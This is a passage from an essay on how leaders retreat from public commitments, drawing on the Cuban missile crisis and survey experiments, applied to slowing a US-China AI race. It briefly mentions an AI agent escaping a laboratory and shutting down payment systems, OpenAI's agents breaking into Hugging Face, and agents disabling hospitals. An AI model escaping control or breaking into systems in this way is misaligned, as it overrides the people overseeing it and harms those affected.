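But "human control" is a very loose commitment. A Chinese company could train a far more powerful model next month and still say that people controlled it throughout. Xi has not said what level of capability would be too dangerous or what tests a model must pass. The American president's promise not to slow down is more specific than anything Xi has said in favour of restraint.

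Xi's argument could even make some safety agreements harder for him to accept. He told Trump that the two countries should not be on guard against each other, and the China Economic Net commentary criticized technology and trade barriers in the same passage that called for cooperation. Chinese officials who have linked safety to openness in this way might find it awkward to sign a deal on dangerous models while Washington still withheld its best chips, because they would have to explain why China was helping a country trying to hold it back.

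Inspection would test Xi's public line more than talks would. If the Americans offered to open their laboratories and asked to see a Chinese training run in return, Xi could not easily reply that speed mattered more than human control, though he could still object that the inspectors were spies.

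## Ways to retreat: new reasons, secrecy and matched steps

Trump probably believes what he says about the AI race, so for now he has no use for a way out of it. But a serious accident could change his mind, and a later president might take office already wanting to slow down, after both parties had spent years talking about winning. Leaders in similar positions have retreated without help from an international body. Some pointed to changed facts or relied on a reputation for toughness. Others kept the retreat secret, or made it in small public steps that a rival could match.

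### Changed facts

A leader who backs down can say that the facts have changed and claim to have been right both times, rather than admit a mistake and look incompetent. The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this excuse in a survey experiment published in 2012. They gave Americans a story like Tomz's. Some respondents also read that the president had received new information suggesting the conflict was not in American interests, and that military experts agreed the country should stay out.

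*Backing Out or Backing In* reports an experiment in which 33 percent of people who read that the president had stayed out from the start approved of him, compared with 39 percent of those who read that he had dropped a threat because of new information. This suggests that a leader with a good explanation for changing course loses little or no approval. It does not show that changing course makes a leader more popular, because the gap is small enough to be chance.

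The 2014 experiment in *Backing Out or Backing In* borrowed this wording. For a president who dropped a threat, new information raised approval from 29 to 65 percent, 14 points above that of a president who had never made one. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and the agreement of military experts each reduced the penalty, though the intelligence helped slightly more. A leader may not need new intelligence, since *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that both Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying that it served American interests.

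The tests of new information made it easy for the president to justify backing down, because the researchers told respondents that the information existed and that the experts agreed. A real president has to make that case himself while his opponents call it an excuse. AI experts also disagree about the dangers far more than the fictional generals in those tests did.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down the payment systems of three states for two days. The president says he ruled out slowing AI development before anyone had seen such an accident. He asks companies not to train larger systems until investigators know how the agent escaped. Voters can see the damage that led to the request. In the earlier notation, the accident raises $B$, the value he puts on slowing down, and his explanation lowers $P_1$, the penalty for slowing down after his speeches.

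His critics would reply that this was not new, since thousands of people had warned him and he had compared their fears to hoaxes. A more careful president could protect himself by saying in advance what would change his mind. If he had promised to go at full speed "unless a model gets out of a laboratory", he could slow down after an escape without breaking his word.

An accident also helps a leader retreat only if the leader chooses to treat it as a reason to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, but two months later Trump ruled out slowing AI development. Another president might argue that an escape proves the country needs better AI sooner to defend itself.

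A leader can also cite new information to justify leaving a pause. In the 2014 experiment, approval of a president who entered a war after promising to stay out rose from 41 to 51 percent if he cited new information. A president who had agreed to slow AI development could say that new intelligence showed China speeding up, and the public would have trouble checking the claim.

### A reputation for toughness

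Richard Nixon made his name in the late 1940s by pursuing suspected communists. In February 1972 he visited communist China, which the United States had refused to recognise for more than twenty years. Some conservatives were appalled, and John Ashbrook, a Republican congressman, ran against him for the party's nomination. Nixon beat him easily and then won 49 of the 50 states. Americans still say that "only Nixon could go to China", meaning that voters would have accused a more dovish president of appeasement.

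Nixon's trip cannot prove this, since no dovish president tried the same thing in the same year. Nixon also had a good strategic argument, because both countries feared the Soviet Union. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the saying with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They described an American president, either a hawk or a dove, who kept the existing policy towards China or made a peaceful gesture. Respondents then learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage.

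According to Good Authority, a political science site, the gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. Voters had more confidence in a peace policy when a hawk pursued it, and they took the gesture as a sign that the hawk was a moderate. The hawk's advantage held even when the gesture failed, which matters to a leader who cannot know how Beijing will respond.

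Imagine two presidents who each propose that American and Chinese companies train no larger models for six months. One has spent her career tightening chip controls, and the other has always called for cooperation with Beijing. Both start with 40 percent of voters disapproving of them. If the experiment's figures applied exactly to AI, the proposal would raise disapproval to 52 percent for the first president and 75 percent for the second.

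She still loses 12 points. The experiments also tested the effect of a leader's reputation, not of a promise, so if she had vowed never to slow down, she might lose more support for breaking that vow. Technology investors who trust her on China may still object to any limit on growth.

The larger problem is that hawks are less likely to want the deal. A president who has spent twenty years warning about China will usually put a low value on slowing down, and a low $P_1$ makes no difference if $B$ is even lower. So toughness mostly helps a hawk who has already changed her mind. Trump could claim some of this advantage because of his 2025 trade war, but he may be losing it by calling Xi "my friend".

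A hawk's concessions may also be less convincing abroad. In a 2021 survey experiment, Americans read about a Russian leader who closed one of his country's seven Arctic bases, in a region where the United States was stronger. About 30 percent wanted to close American bases in return if he was a hawk, and about 46 percent if he was a dove. People doubted that the hawk wanted peace, and the gap between the two percentages did not narrow significantly when the leader closed five bases instead of one.

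If Chinese officials reason the same way, they will least trust an offer from the American president who can most easily win support for restraint at home. That is a big assumption, because the respondents were ordinary Americans, and Chinese officials know much more about a president than whether people call her a hawk.

### Keeping it quiet

Nixon's reputation protected him, and so did secrecy. His adviser Henry Kissinger arranged Nixon's visit during a secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, so opponents could not attack the plan until the two governments had agreed on it.

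Standard audience cost theory does not easily explain why leaders would conduct a crisis in private, since a leader can abandon a threat the public never heard without embarrassment. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, pointed out that the leader who receives the threat also has an audience. Yielding to a public threat would humiliate him, but he can yield to a private one without his voters knowing he was threatened.

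These effects can cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war would do the threatened leader 10 units of harm, and that he multiplies this by the chance that the threat is real.

| | Public threat | Private threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat is real | 80% | 40% |
| Expected cost of defying it | 8 | 4 |
| Cost of yielding to it | 7 | 3 |

The leader yields in both cases because he would lose more by defying the threat. This illustrates Kurizaki's main result, that a private threat can be just as compelling as a public one even though it is less credible. But if the leader thought a private threat had only a 20 percent chance of being real, he would expect to lose 2 by defying it, and he would not yield.

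Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada, whose foreign policy Britain still controlled. In 1903 a tribunal of American, Canadian and British members met to settle it. Theodore Roosevelt privately let the British know that he would draw the line himself if the tribunal did not support the American claim. The British judge sided with the Americans. Canadians were furious, but Britain had accepted a legal ruling without visibly giving in to a threat.

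Private messages may also be more believable than the theory assumes. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to over 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private Soviet statements had more effect than public ones, which were noisier, and Soviet actions had more effect than either. The evidence comes from one crisis between two governments, though it was among the most dangerous of the Cold War.

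A private understanding on AI would not need a threat. Suppose the American and Chinese presidents agree that no company in either country will start a training run above a certain size for a year. They could reach this agreement through the talks their officials already hold. Each president quietly asks a few company heads to comply, and neither president announces anything. The American president can go on saying that there will be no brakes, so voters do not see him break a promise.

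If leaders hide a concession from voters, a rival may not be able to see it either. When Kennedy secretly promised in 1962 to take American missiles out of Turkey, Moscow could check whether they had gone. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. To be certain the other was complying, each side would need people or equipment inside the other's data centres, and then many more people would know about the deal.

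The more people know, the likelier it is to leak. Let $q$ be the chance of a leak and $h$ the extra penalty for having hidden the deal. A leader who slows down openly pays $P_1$. One who does it secretly pays $P_0$, the price of slowing had he never talked about a race, unless the secret gets out, in which case he pays $P_1 + h$. On average, secrecy costs less if

$$q < \frac{P_1 - P_0}{P_1 - P_0 + h}.$$

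With $P_0 = 2$, $P_1 = 7$ and $h = 5$, secrecy is the better choice if the chance of a leak is below one half. If a leak has a 10 percent chance of happening each month, the chance that the secret has leaked is 47 percent after six months and 52 percent after seven. Secrecy is therefore better suited to arranging a deal, as Kissinger did, than to hiding one for years. Such a secret would be particularly hard to keep at AI companies, given their employees' public letter and the customers' lawsuit over an alleged pact.

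### Steps that invite a reply

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the opposite approach, in which a leader announces everything in advance. He described it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

Osgood thought two frightened rivals could not negotiate their way out of an arms race, because each would read any offer as a trick. He wanted one of them to begin alone. Its leader would say publicly that he meant to reduce tension, announce a small concession with a date, and make it on that date whether or not the other side had promised anything. The leader would invite a reply but let the rival choose what to offer. The rival had to be able to check each step, and no step could leave the country unable to retaliate against an attack. If the rival responded, the next step would be larger,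 but if it took advantage, the leader would resist firmly on that point and keep the offer of further steps open.

A leader can limit his losses by making concessions in stages. If he would lose 10 by making them all at once to a rival who then cheated, he could start with a concession worth 1, followed by 2, 3 and 4. He would then risk only 1 before learning how the rival behaved. If he makes the first concession before anyone demands it, neither he nor the rival who responds appears to be giving in. Survey experiments on negotiated compromise suggest that leaders lose less support at home if they propose the compromise themselves.

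Whether or not Kennedy had Osgood in mind, he did something similar on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University in Washington, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that talks on a nuclear test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

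Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. On 20 June the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished the treaty on 25 July, and in September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The test ban was easier to accept than the joint moon flight Kennedy proposed that same month, partly because each country could stop certain tests without joining its programme to the other's.

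The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the exchange "the Kennedy experiment", but the speech's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before the speech, and the missile crisis had frightened both men. Neither country was testing in the atmosphere that June, so Kennedy gave up almost nothing at the time by pausing. He also had to promise an active programme of underground tests to win over his generals, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty. The speech probably made it easier to reach an agreement that both leaders already wanted, and the agreement did little to slow the arms race.

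An earlier pause shows what can go wrong. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated, but they had no treaty. At the end of August 1961 the Soviets announced that they would resume. They tested a bomb on 1 September and, eight weeks later, the largest one ever exploded. They must have been preparing for months while the Americans kept to the pause.

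### Giving up something of little use

A leader can sometimes retreat alone and present it as strength. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defences such as vaccines.

Nixon's advisers had concluded that germs were unpredictable weapons that the United States did not need, because it could answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Cheap biological weapons would mostly help weaker countries. Nixon put the nuclear threat more bluntly to his speechwriter William Safire: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Giving up biological weapons for that reason did not sound like backing down.

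Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons helped lead to the 1972 treaty banning them, but the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Nixon's choice still made sense for the United States, because the country didn't need biological weapons even if the Soviets had them.

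Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a poor model for a general AI slowdown because he thought the weapons were nearly worthless, whereas American leaders think advanced AI is the most valuable technology they have. A president could copy him on narrower points, perhaps by forbidding American laboratories to train a model to design new diseases and adding that a country with the world's best AI doesn't need such a model.

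### A pause with an end date

Osgood's scheme suggests an AI pause with a fixed end date, unlike the open-ended one that companies and campaigners usually discuss. Suppose a president announces in January that from 1 March no American company will start a training run above a stated size for 30 days. He lets outside evaluators check, and he invites China to do something comparable. If China does, he offers 60 days more and asks for inspections on both sides. If it does not, the companies start again on 31 March.

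The end date spares him some embarrassment. He can restart on schedule without breaking a promise, and if he extends the pause, he can point to what China did in return. A short pause also puts little of the American lead at risk. DeepSeek took about four months to release a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model, so a Chinese company that kept working through a 30-day pause might close a quarter of a gap that size. Over a 90-day pause, it could close three quarters.

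China's leaders could make it easier for the president to back down. *Untying Hands* (2021) tested ways one state can do this for another's leader, and found that reassurance, counterthreats and appeals to shared norms could all reduce the public backlash. Xi could promise that Chinese companies would not use the pause to catch up, which would give the president an answer to his critics. He could also let the president call the result a victory. Kai Quek and John Koo studied this "win-win" approach during the US-China trade war, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. One side backs down but persuades its own public that it has won, and the other wins because its rival backed down.

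But China has reasons not to reply. It is behind in AI models, so matching the pause would hold it in second place. In a version of the Arctic experiment that made the United States the weaker side, only 18 percent of Americans wanted to match Russia's closure of a single base, while 44 percent did when Russia closed seven of its nine bases and so gave up its advantage. Beijing may likewise see a 30-day American pause as too small a concession to match.

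Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to check than compliance with the 1963 test ban treaty. Negotiators left underground tests out of that treaty because they could not agree on inspections, whereas each country could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. The nearest AI equivalent of an atmospheric test is the release of a new model, which everyone can see. Leaders could pause releases with very little inspection, but companies could keep training models in private, much as the superpowers kept testing underground.

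If China ignores the offer, the president loses a month but can then argue for racing on the grounds that he stopped and China did not. The next president who wants to slow down will have to explain why China would respond differently.

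## How an international body gives a leader cover

A US president who pauses AI development has to defend a decision that was his alone if China does not pause too. If the UN secretary-general had asked both countries to pause, the president could say he had agreed to that request, and Xi would have to explain why China had not.

A third party can give a leader cover by requesting, proposing or ruling on a concession. The leader then gives way to the third party instead of to his rival, and his audience judges the retreat less harshly than if the rival had forced it. Two drivers who meet in a narrow lane may both refuse to reverse, but if a passer-by offers to guide one of them back, that driver can reverse as a favour to the passer-by.

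The audience may not accept this cover. The Cuban missile crisis is a good case for studying how far it can work, because Kennedy taped many of his advisers' meetings and officials kept notes of his phone calls.

### U Thant's first appeal

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Six days later he announced on television that the navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine, because a blockade is legally an act of war. Khrushchev condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. Both men had committed themselves in public, and Soviet ships were still sailing towards the American ones.

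Almost half of the UN's members, most of them allied with neither superpower, urged the acting secretary-general, U Thant of Burma, to step in. On 24 October 1962, a few hours after the US quarantine of Cuba took effect, he sent Kennedy and Khrushchev identical messages. He asked the Soviets to suspend arms shipments and the Americans to suspend the quarantine, both voluntarily, for two or three weeks of talks.

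*Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk 2009) describes how badly officials on both sides took U Thant's proposal. It had not mentioned the missiles, so the Americans feared having to lift the quarantine while the Soviets finished the sites. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, asked U Thant to delay the message for a day, but he refused. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy it was "a very dangerous message". The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, scolded U Thant for not condemning the blockade. Khrushchev accepted the proposal the next day, which embarrassed Zorin.

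By accepting U Thant's appeal, Khrushchev could present a retreat he had already ordered as cooperation with the UN. Kennedy's advisers knew on 24 October that many of the Soviet ships had turned round, and Khrushchev did not answer U Thant until the 25th. Stevenson later told the Senate that U Thant's intervention had made the ships turn away, which probably gives U Thant too much credit.

### A request that Kennedy wrote for his rival

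On the night of 24 October 1962, with some Soviet ships still heading for Cuba, Kennedy received a letter in which Khrushchev accused the Americans of piracy and refused to tell his captains to obey them. Letting the ships through would make Kennedy look weak, but stopping them might start a war. At 11.15 he telephoned George Ball, the under secretary of state, and said he wanted to let the Soviets stop "without looking like they completely crawled down". He proposed that U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, ask them to stop.

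Stevenson got U Thant out of bed, and U Thant agreed. At two in the morning Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, cabled the exact points he wanted U Thant to make, and at 10.30 Stevenson handed them over on a single typed page. U Thant was to express concern that a clash at sea would destroy any chance of talks. He was also to say he hoped Soviet ships would stay out of the area for a limited time, and was confident the Americans would then avoid a confrontation.

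U Thant sent this to Khrushchev that afternoon, almost word for word, and presented it as his own idea. In a separate message, he asked Kennedy to keep American ships from confronting Soviet ones. In *Telegram 1458 from USUN to Rusk, October 24*, Stevenson (1962) passed on U Thant's offer to tell Khrushchev what Kennedy had agreed to do. Each leader could therefore promise restraint to the secretary-general and learn from him that the other had done the same.

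Kennedy agreed at once, provided the Soviets agreed too. On the 26th Khrushchev replied that he had ordered his ships to stay out of the area, "as you recommend", though only for a short time.

U Thant also gave Kennedy a reason to wait. Kennedy told Macmillan that he did not want to sink a ship while U Thant was supposedly arranging for the Russians to stay away. Rusk argued on the same grounds against adding fuel to the list of banned cargoes and against dropping flares over Cuba for night photography.

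### The missiles in Turkey

The missiles already in Cuba were a harder problem. On 24 October U Thant had suggested to the Security Council that the Soviets might withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade. He said he had taken the idea from remarks by Cuba's president. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official may have suggested it to him. If so, both superpowers were using U Thant to pass on their own proposals.

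Khrushchev offered roughly this trade in a letter on the 26th. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought the Jupiters had no military use and that any rational person would see the exchange as "a very fair trade". But the Turkish government rejected it, and many of his advisers did not want to link the two sets of missiles. If Kennedy gave way in public, other allies might conclude that he would bargain away their defences too.

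Kennedy therefore accepted the offer of the 26th and ignored the later one. That evening his brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the Jupiters. He warned that the promise would lapse if the Soviets ever mentioned it. Most of Kennedy's advisers did not know about the promise.

Kennedy also had a backup plan in case Khrushchev refused a secret trade. Rusk gave a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former senior UN official then at Columbia University. On Rusk's signal, Cordier would pass it to U Thant, who would publicly propose that both sides remove their missiles. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy would have been accepting his own proposal "laundered through Thant".

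On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, so Rusk never sent the signal. Rusk disclosed the plan only in 1987, in a letter that the Los Angeles Times covered in *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, and his memory may have been wrong in places after 25 years. The plan also depended on the consent of U Thant, who had turned down an American request three days earlier.

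A method that saves face for one leader can embarrass the other. The secret promise hid the missile trade from the public, so Khrushchev could not tell the world that Kennedy had agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, Cuba was among their complaints. Under the Cordier plan, Kennedy would have accepted the trade publicly in response to a UN appeal, which would have been riskier for him but better for Khrushchev.

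Fear did more than U Thant to end the crisis. Soviet forces in Cuba had shot down an American spy plane, American forces were one step from a war footing, and Fidel Castro expected an invasion. On the 28th, before he had heard about Robert Kennedy's promise, Khrushchev told his colleagues that they had to retreat to save the world. The value he put on stopping, $B$ in the earlier notation, had risen so far that he would probably have stopped without any cover. U Thant mattered more earlier, on the 25th and 26th, when his second appeal helped keep the ships apart while the two leaders exchanged letters.

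U Thant had less success with Castro. Khrushchev had agreed to UN inspection of the missile sites without consulting Castro. When U Thant flew to Havana on 30 October, Castro told him that inspectors would violate Cuba's sovereignty. Castro didn't want the deal, so a polite way to accept it didn't help him. Americans instead counted the missiles at sea from ships and planes, after Soviet crews had pulled back the canvas that covered them.

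### Testing the excuse on the public

Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked whether a nationalist public would accept such an excuse. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, they described an imaginary conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. Some respondents read no justification. Others read that he would use economic sanctions instead of force, that China was a peaceful nation, that conflict would harm its development, or that he had accepted UN mediation. Each of these justifications raised his approval. Another group read that he had backed down in response to American military threats, and his approval was lower than with no justification, especially among nationalists and hawks.

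China backs down in every version, so the difference between the UN and the American threats is good evidence that people care who a leader yields to. It is weaker evidence for international bodies in particular, because three excuses that involved no third party also worked. Chinese respondents may also have already liked the UN. Dooley (2014) reported a poll in which most Chinese citizens thought the UN was the right place to settle the maritime disputes with Japan.

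Nguyen Cao, in *To war or not to war*, put a harsher story to 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021. China occupies part of the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. The Japanese government takes a tough stance and then backs down, for one of these reasons:

| Reason the government gave | Approval |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| China threatened economic sanctions | 22% |
| It was calling for UN mediation | 35% |
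| China threatened war | 36% |
| Retaking the territory would cost many lives | 38% |
| It would take China to an international court | 42% |

UN mediation won the government no more approval than admitting that China might start a war. Going to the court won the most, perhaps because suing China is a way of retaliating and because many Japanese expect to win, but most people still did not approve. In an earlier experiment by Kohama, Quek and Tago, Japan backed down without having lost any territory, and UN mediation raised approval from about 45 to about 60 percent. The gain was similar in the two experiments, but in the milder crisis it was enough to give the government majority support.

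These excuses work mostly at home. Kohama, Quek and Tago also measured how backing down affects a leader's reputation abroad, and found that the excuses generally did not repair the damage, according to the University of Hong Kong. An American president who slowed AI development at the UN's request might satisfy his voters and still look weak to China's leaders. He could accept that more easily if the same request had also led China to slow down.

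### When leaders look for cover

Leaders behave as if cover helps them. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, studied nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory and found that governments turned to a court or arbitrator instead of bargaining more often when domestic opponents could hold the leader to account and when the public cared a great deal about the dispute. A leader who loses territory in court can tell voters that the judges gave him no choice, which he can't say if he gave it up in negotiations.

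Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, found a similar pattern in international crises since the First World War. Mediation was more likely when leaders could expect trouble at home for seeking peace. When the conflict was very destructive, they seemed to need less cover, presumably because everyone could see why they were stopping. Leaders would probably also need less cover after a terrible AI accident.

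Neither study shows that seeking cover helped leaders keep their jobs. Agreements reached this way also may not last. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, used crises from 1918 to 2001 to test the idea that mediators help rivals settle but create incentives that fade along with the mediator's influence. A president who slows AI development mainly because the UN is watching may speed up again when the UN's attention moves elsewhere.

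### Why Security Council approval persuades people

Most research on why international bodies sway the public concerns the UN Security Council and the use of force. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that American presidents gained up to nine more points of approval in a military dispute when the Council supported them. Chapman's *Securing Approval* (2011) attributes such effects to the Council's membership. Voters know little about a distant crisis, but they know that some Council members seldom favour American wars. If even those members agree to one, it is probably less reckless than it looks. Voters would learn much less from the approval of a group of close allies.

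The same logic applies to a body that asks for restraint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI development is dangerously fast. A group of countries with no AI industry would call for a slowdown 95 percent of the time if the danger were real and 90 percent of the time if it weren't, so its call would raise her estimate only to 31 percent. A group that includes the countries leading the race would be much more reluctant. It might call for a slowdown 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent of the time if it weren't, in which case its call would raise her estimate to 84 percent.

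Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that the Council's authority comes instead from governments and their publics treating its approval as a sign that a powerful state is staying within limits the other great powers accept. The approval can serve as that sign even if it teaches nobody anything about the crisis itself. A joint request to slow AI would then reassure voters, whatever they thought of the danger, because it showed that the rival had accepted limits too. Both explanations favour a body in which the rivals have a vote, though both come from research on approving force rather than on calling it off.

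### How much time cover buys

In the simple version of Fearon's model, lock-in comes when $at$, the cost of quitting after $t$ months, exceeds $c$, the cost of carrying on. Suppose that cover removes a share $k$ of the cost of quitting. He is then locked in only when

$$(1-k)at > c, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad t > \frac{c}{(1-k)a}.$$

In the earlier example, with $c = 6$ and $a = 2$, setting $k = 0.5$ moves lock-in from month 3 to month 6, so cover that halves the penalty doubles the time the leader has to back down.

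This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured $k$ for a real leader. We cannot calculate $k$ from Nguyen Cao's figures, because the survey had no version in which Japan stood firm and sent troops. Without that comparison, we do not know how much support the government lost by backing down, or what share of that loss the UN restored.

Late cover can still work in an AI race, because a leader can quit even after lock-in, but it must remove much more of the penalty than early cover. Under the same formula, a body that gets a leader out in month $t$ must remove a share of the penalty of at least $1 - c/(at)$. In this example, that is a quarter in month 4 and three quarters in month 12.

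Cover does not reduce $s$, the loss from giving up the thing in dispute. If a president's voters believe that second place would be a disaster, stopping can look worse to them than carrying on, even when $k = 1$ and they forgive him completely for breaking his word. He would need a body that could also change their minds about the danger, as Chapman thinks the Council sometimes does.

### Looking independent and being trusted

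U Thant was less independent than he looked, since the second appeal he sent under his own name was an American text. Dorn and Pauk found the typed page in the UN's archives decades later. If a newspaper had printed it that week, Khrushchev would have seemed to be taking orders from Kennedy, and the appeal would have been useless to him.

An international body can give a leader cover without being neutral. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) used a mathematical model to argue that neutral mediators can be less believable than biased ones. A mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, even if it isn't, so neither side should believe him. A warning from a friend is more convincing. An American president might therefore get better cover from an ally's request than from a neutral body's, as long as his critics could not say that the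 request really came from China.

An international body can give a leader cover only if the people who can punish the leader trust it. Khrushchev had to worry more about his party colleagues than about voters, and on 26 October the party newspaper, *Pravda*, printed U Thant's letter in full on its front page next to Khrushchev's reply. If an American president mainly fears technology investors and party donors, he gains little from a request that impresses only people who already wanted AI to slow down.

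Speed also matters. U Thant's second appeal came only about fifteen hours after Kennedy's call to Ball, because U Thant could send it on his own, without a vote.

### Does an easy exit make promises worthless?

Cover from an international body can also make a leader's threats less convincing. Schelling's driver throws away his steering wheel to show that he can't swerve, which wouldn't work if everyone knew he could easily get another. In the example above, a leader with cover needs six months instead of three to commit himself, so a rival who sees him still holding out in month 4 learns less about whether he would fight. Leaders who expect help backing down may also make threats more carelessly.

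When an international body makes it easier for leaders to back down, their public vows can put less pressure on rivals. This loss is small for vows to win an AI race, which do little to make a rival give way anyway. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, neither superpower had expected UN Secretary-General U Thant to intervene, so the hope that he would help them back down cannot explain how they got into the crisis.

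The objection is more serious for promises of restraint. A president who had agreed to pause AI development could ask an international panel to find that China was cheating, then use the finding to justify resuming. But some research suggests that excuses protect leaders less when they break formal agreements. Quek and two colleagues tested ways for a leader to avoid blame for abandoning an ally, and found that several excuses that help with a broken threat did not help with a broken alliance treaty. If voters see an AI agreement as a treaty, a president may find it easier to drop a vow to win the AI race than a signed promise to slow down.

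### A body the leader has denounced

A UN request could make a slowdown look worse to supporters who share Trump's hostility to "globalist" control of AI, which would make $k$ negative. With $k = -0.5$ in the earlier example, lock-in comes at month 2 instead of month 3.

No experiment seems to have tested whether an international body can give cover to a leader who has attacked it. The closest evidence comes from Chung, a political scientist at Columbia University, who told Chinese citizens that another country had sued China at the World Trade Organization. They became less supportive of international law, especially when the United States had brought the case. So people can turn against an institution when they think a rival is using it, though a lawsuit is more hostile than a request addressed to both sides.

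Leaders sometimes accept help from an institution they have attacked. In 1960 Khrushchev demanded that the UN replace the secretary-general with a committee of three, one from each bloc and one from the neutral countries. Two years later he welcomed U Thant's appeal. But the man he had attacked was Thant's predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, and no Soviet newspaper would point out the contradiction. If an American president changed his mind about the UN, television news would replay his old speeches the same evening.

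## Which forums could give cover for slowing AI

An American president who wanted help in slowing AI could choose from many forums. The United States and China both take part in several, but none seems to have asked a government to slow down.

The Cuban missile crisis and the survey experiments suggest that a forum should include both countries and have the trust of the people who could punish each leader. Officials need to be able to meet there in private. It also helps if the forum can certify facts, such as whether a model can design a virus, and act quickly, as U Thant did. A leader who has denounced a forum will find it awkward to do what it asks.

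### The Security Council

The United States and China are two of the five countries that can veto a Security Council resolution. If the Council asked governments to slow AI development, voters would know that both rivals had accepted the request. According to research on military force, the Council's approval is persuasive because it shows this kind of agreement.

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China's ambassador said there that Beijing wanted the UN to have a central role in setting principles for AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat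 Kariuki thanked the Americans for their leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI.

By September 2025 the US had a new president, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the UN would not control American AI. Some American conservatives approved. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, praised him for telling the UN there was "no way" it would dictate US policy.

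France convened the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. That week, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with only five speeches four years earlier.

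Sam Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to start with agreements so narrow that every country could support them, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify countries' commitments, common tests for dangerous models, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. He repeated his call to pace frontier AI development and promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each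 release safe.

Two other speakers asked for more openness about incidents. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, which the new warning channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. He suggested making AI companies share full records of what their agents do.

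None of these requests called for the Council to ask governments to slow down. That was probably tactful, since the United States would have vetoed such a resolution, but a president could not use a resolution on testing standards to justify a six-month pause. Altman told the Council that OpenAI was not "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). That statement made it harder for him to say later that competition left him no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models since they first called for a slower pace.

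Kratsios answered that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Russia, which also has a veto, wanted each state to decide its own controls and any talks to proceed by consensus between governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

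According to Roytburg, Pakistan warned that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". So a resolution would have to satisfy both one government that opposes any restraint and others that suspect safety rules are a way to keep them behind.

The Council has done little on AI. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that four of the Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. A joint statement is much weaker than a resolution. Still, the Council can meet within hours and behind closed doors. If AI agents shut down hospitals in several countries, it would be an obvious place for governments to gather, though its members would need somebody else to tell them what had happened.

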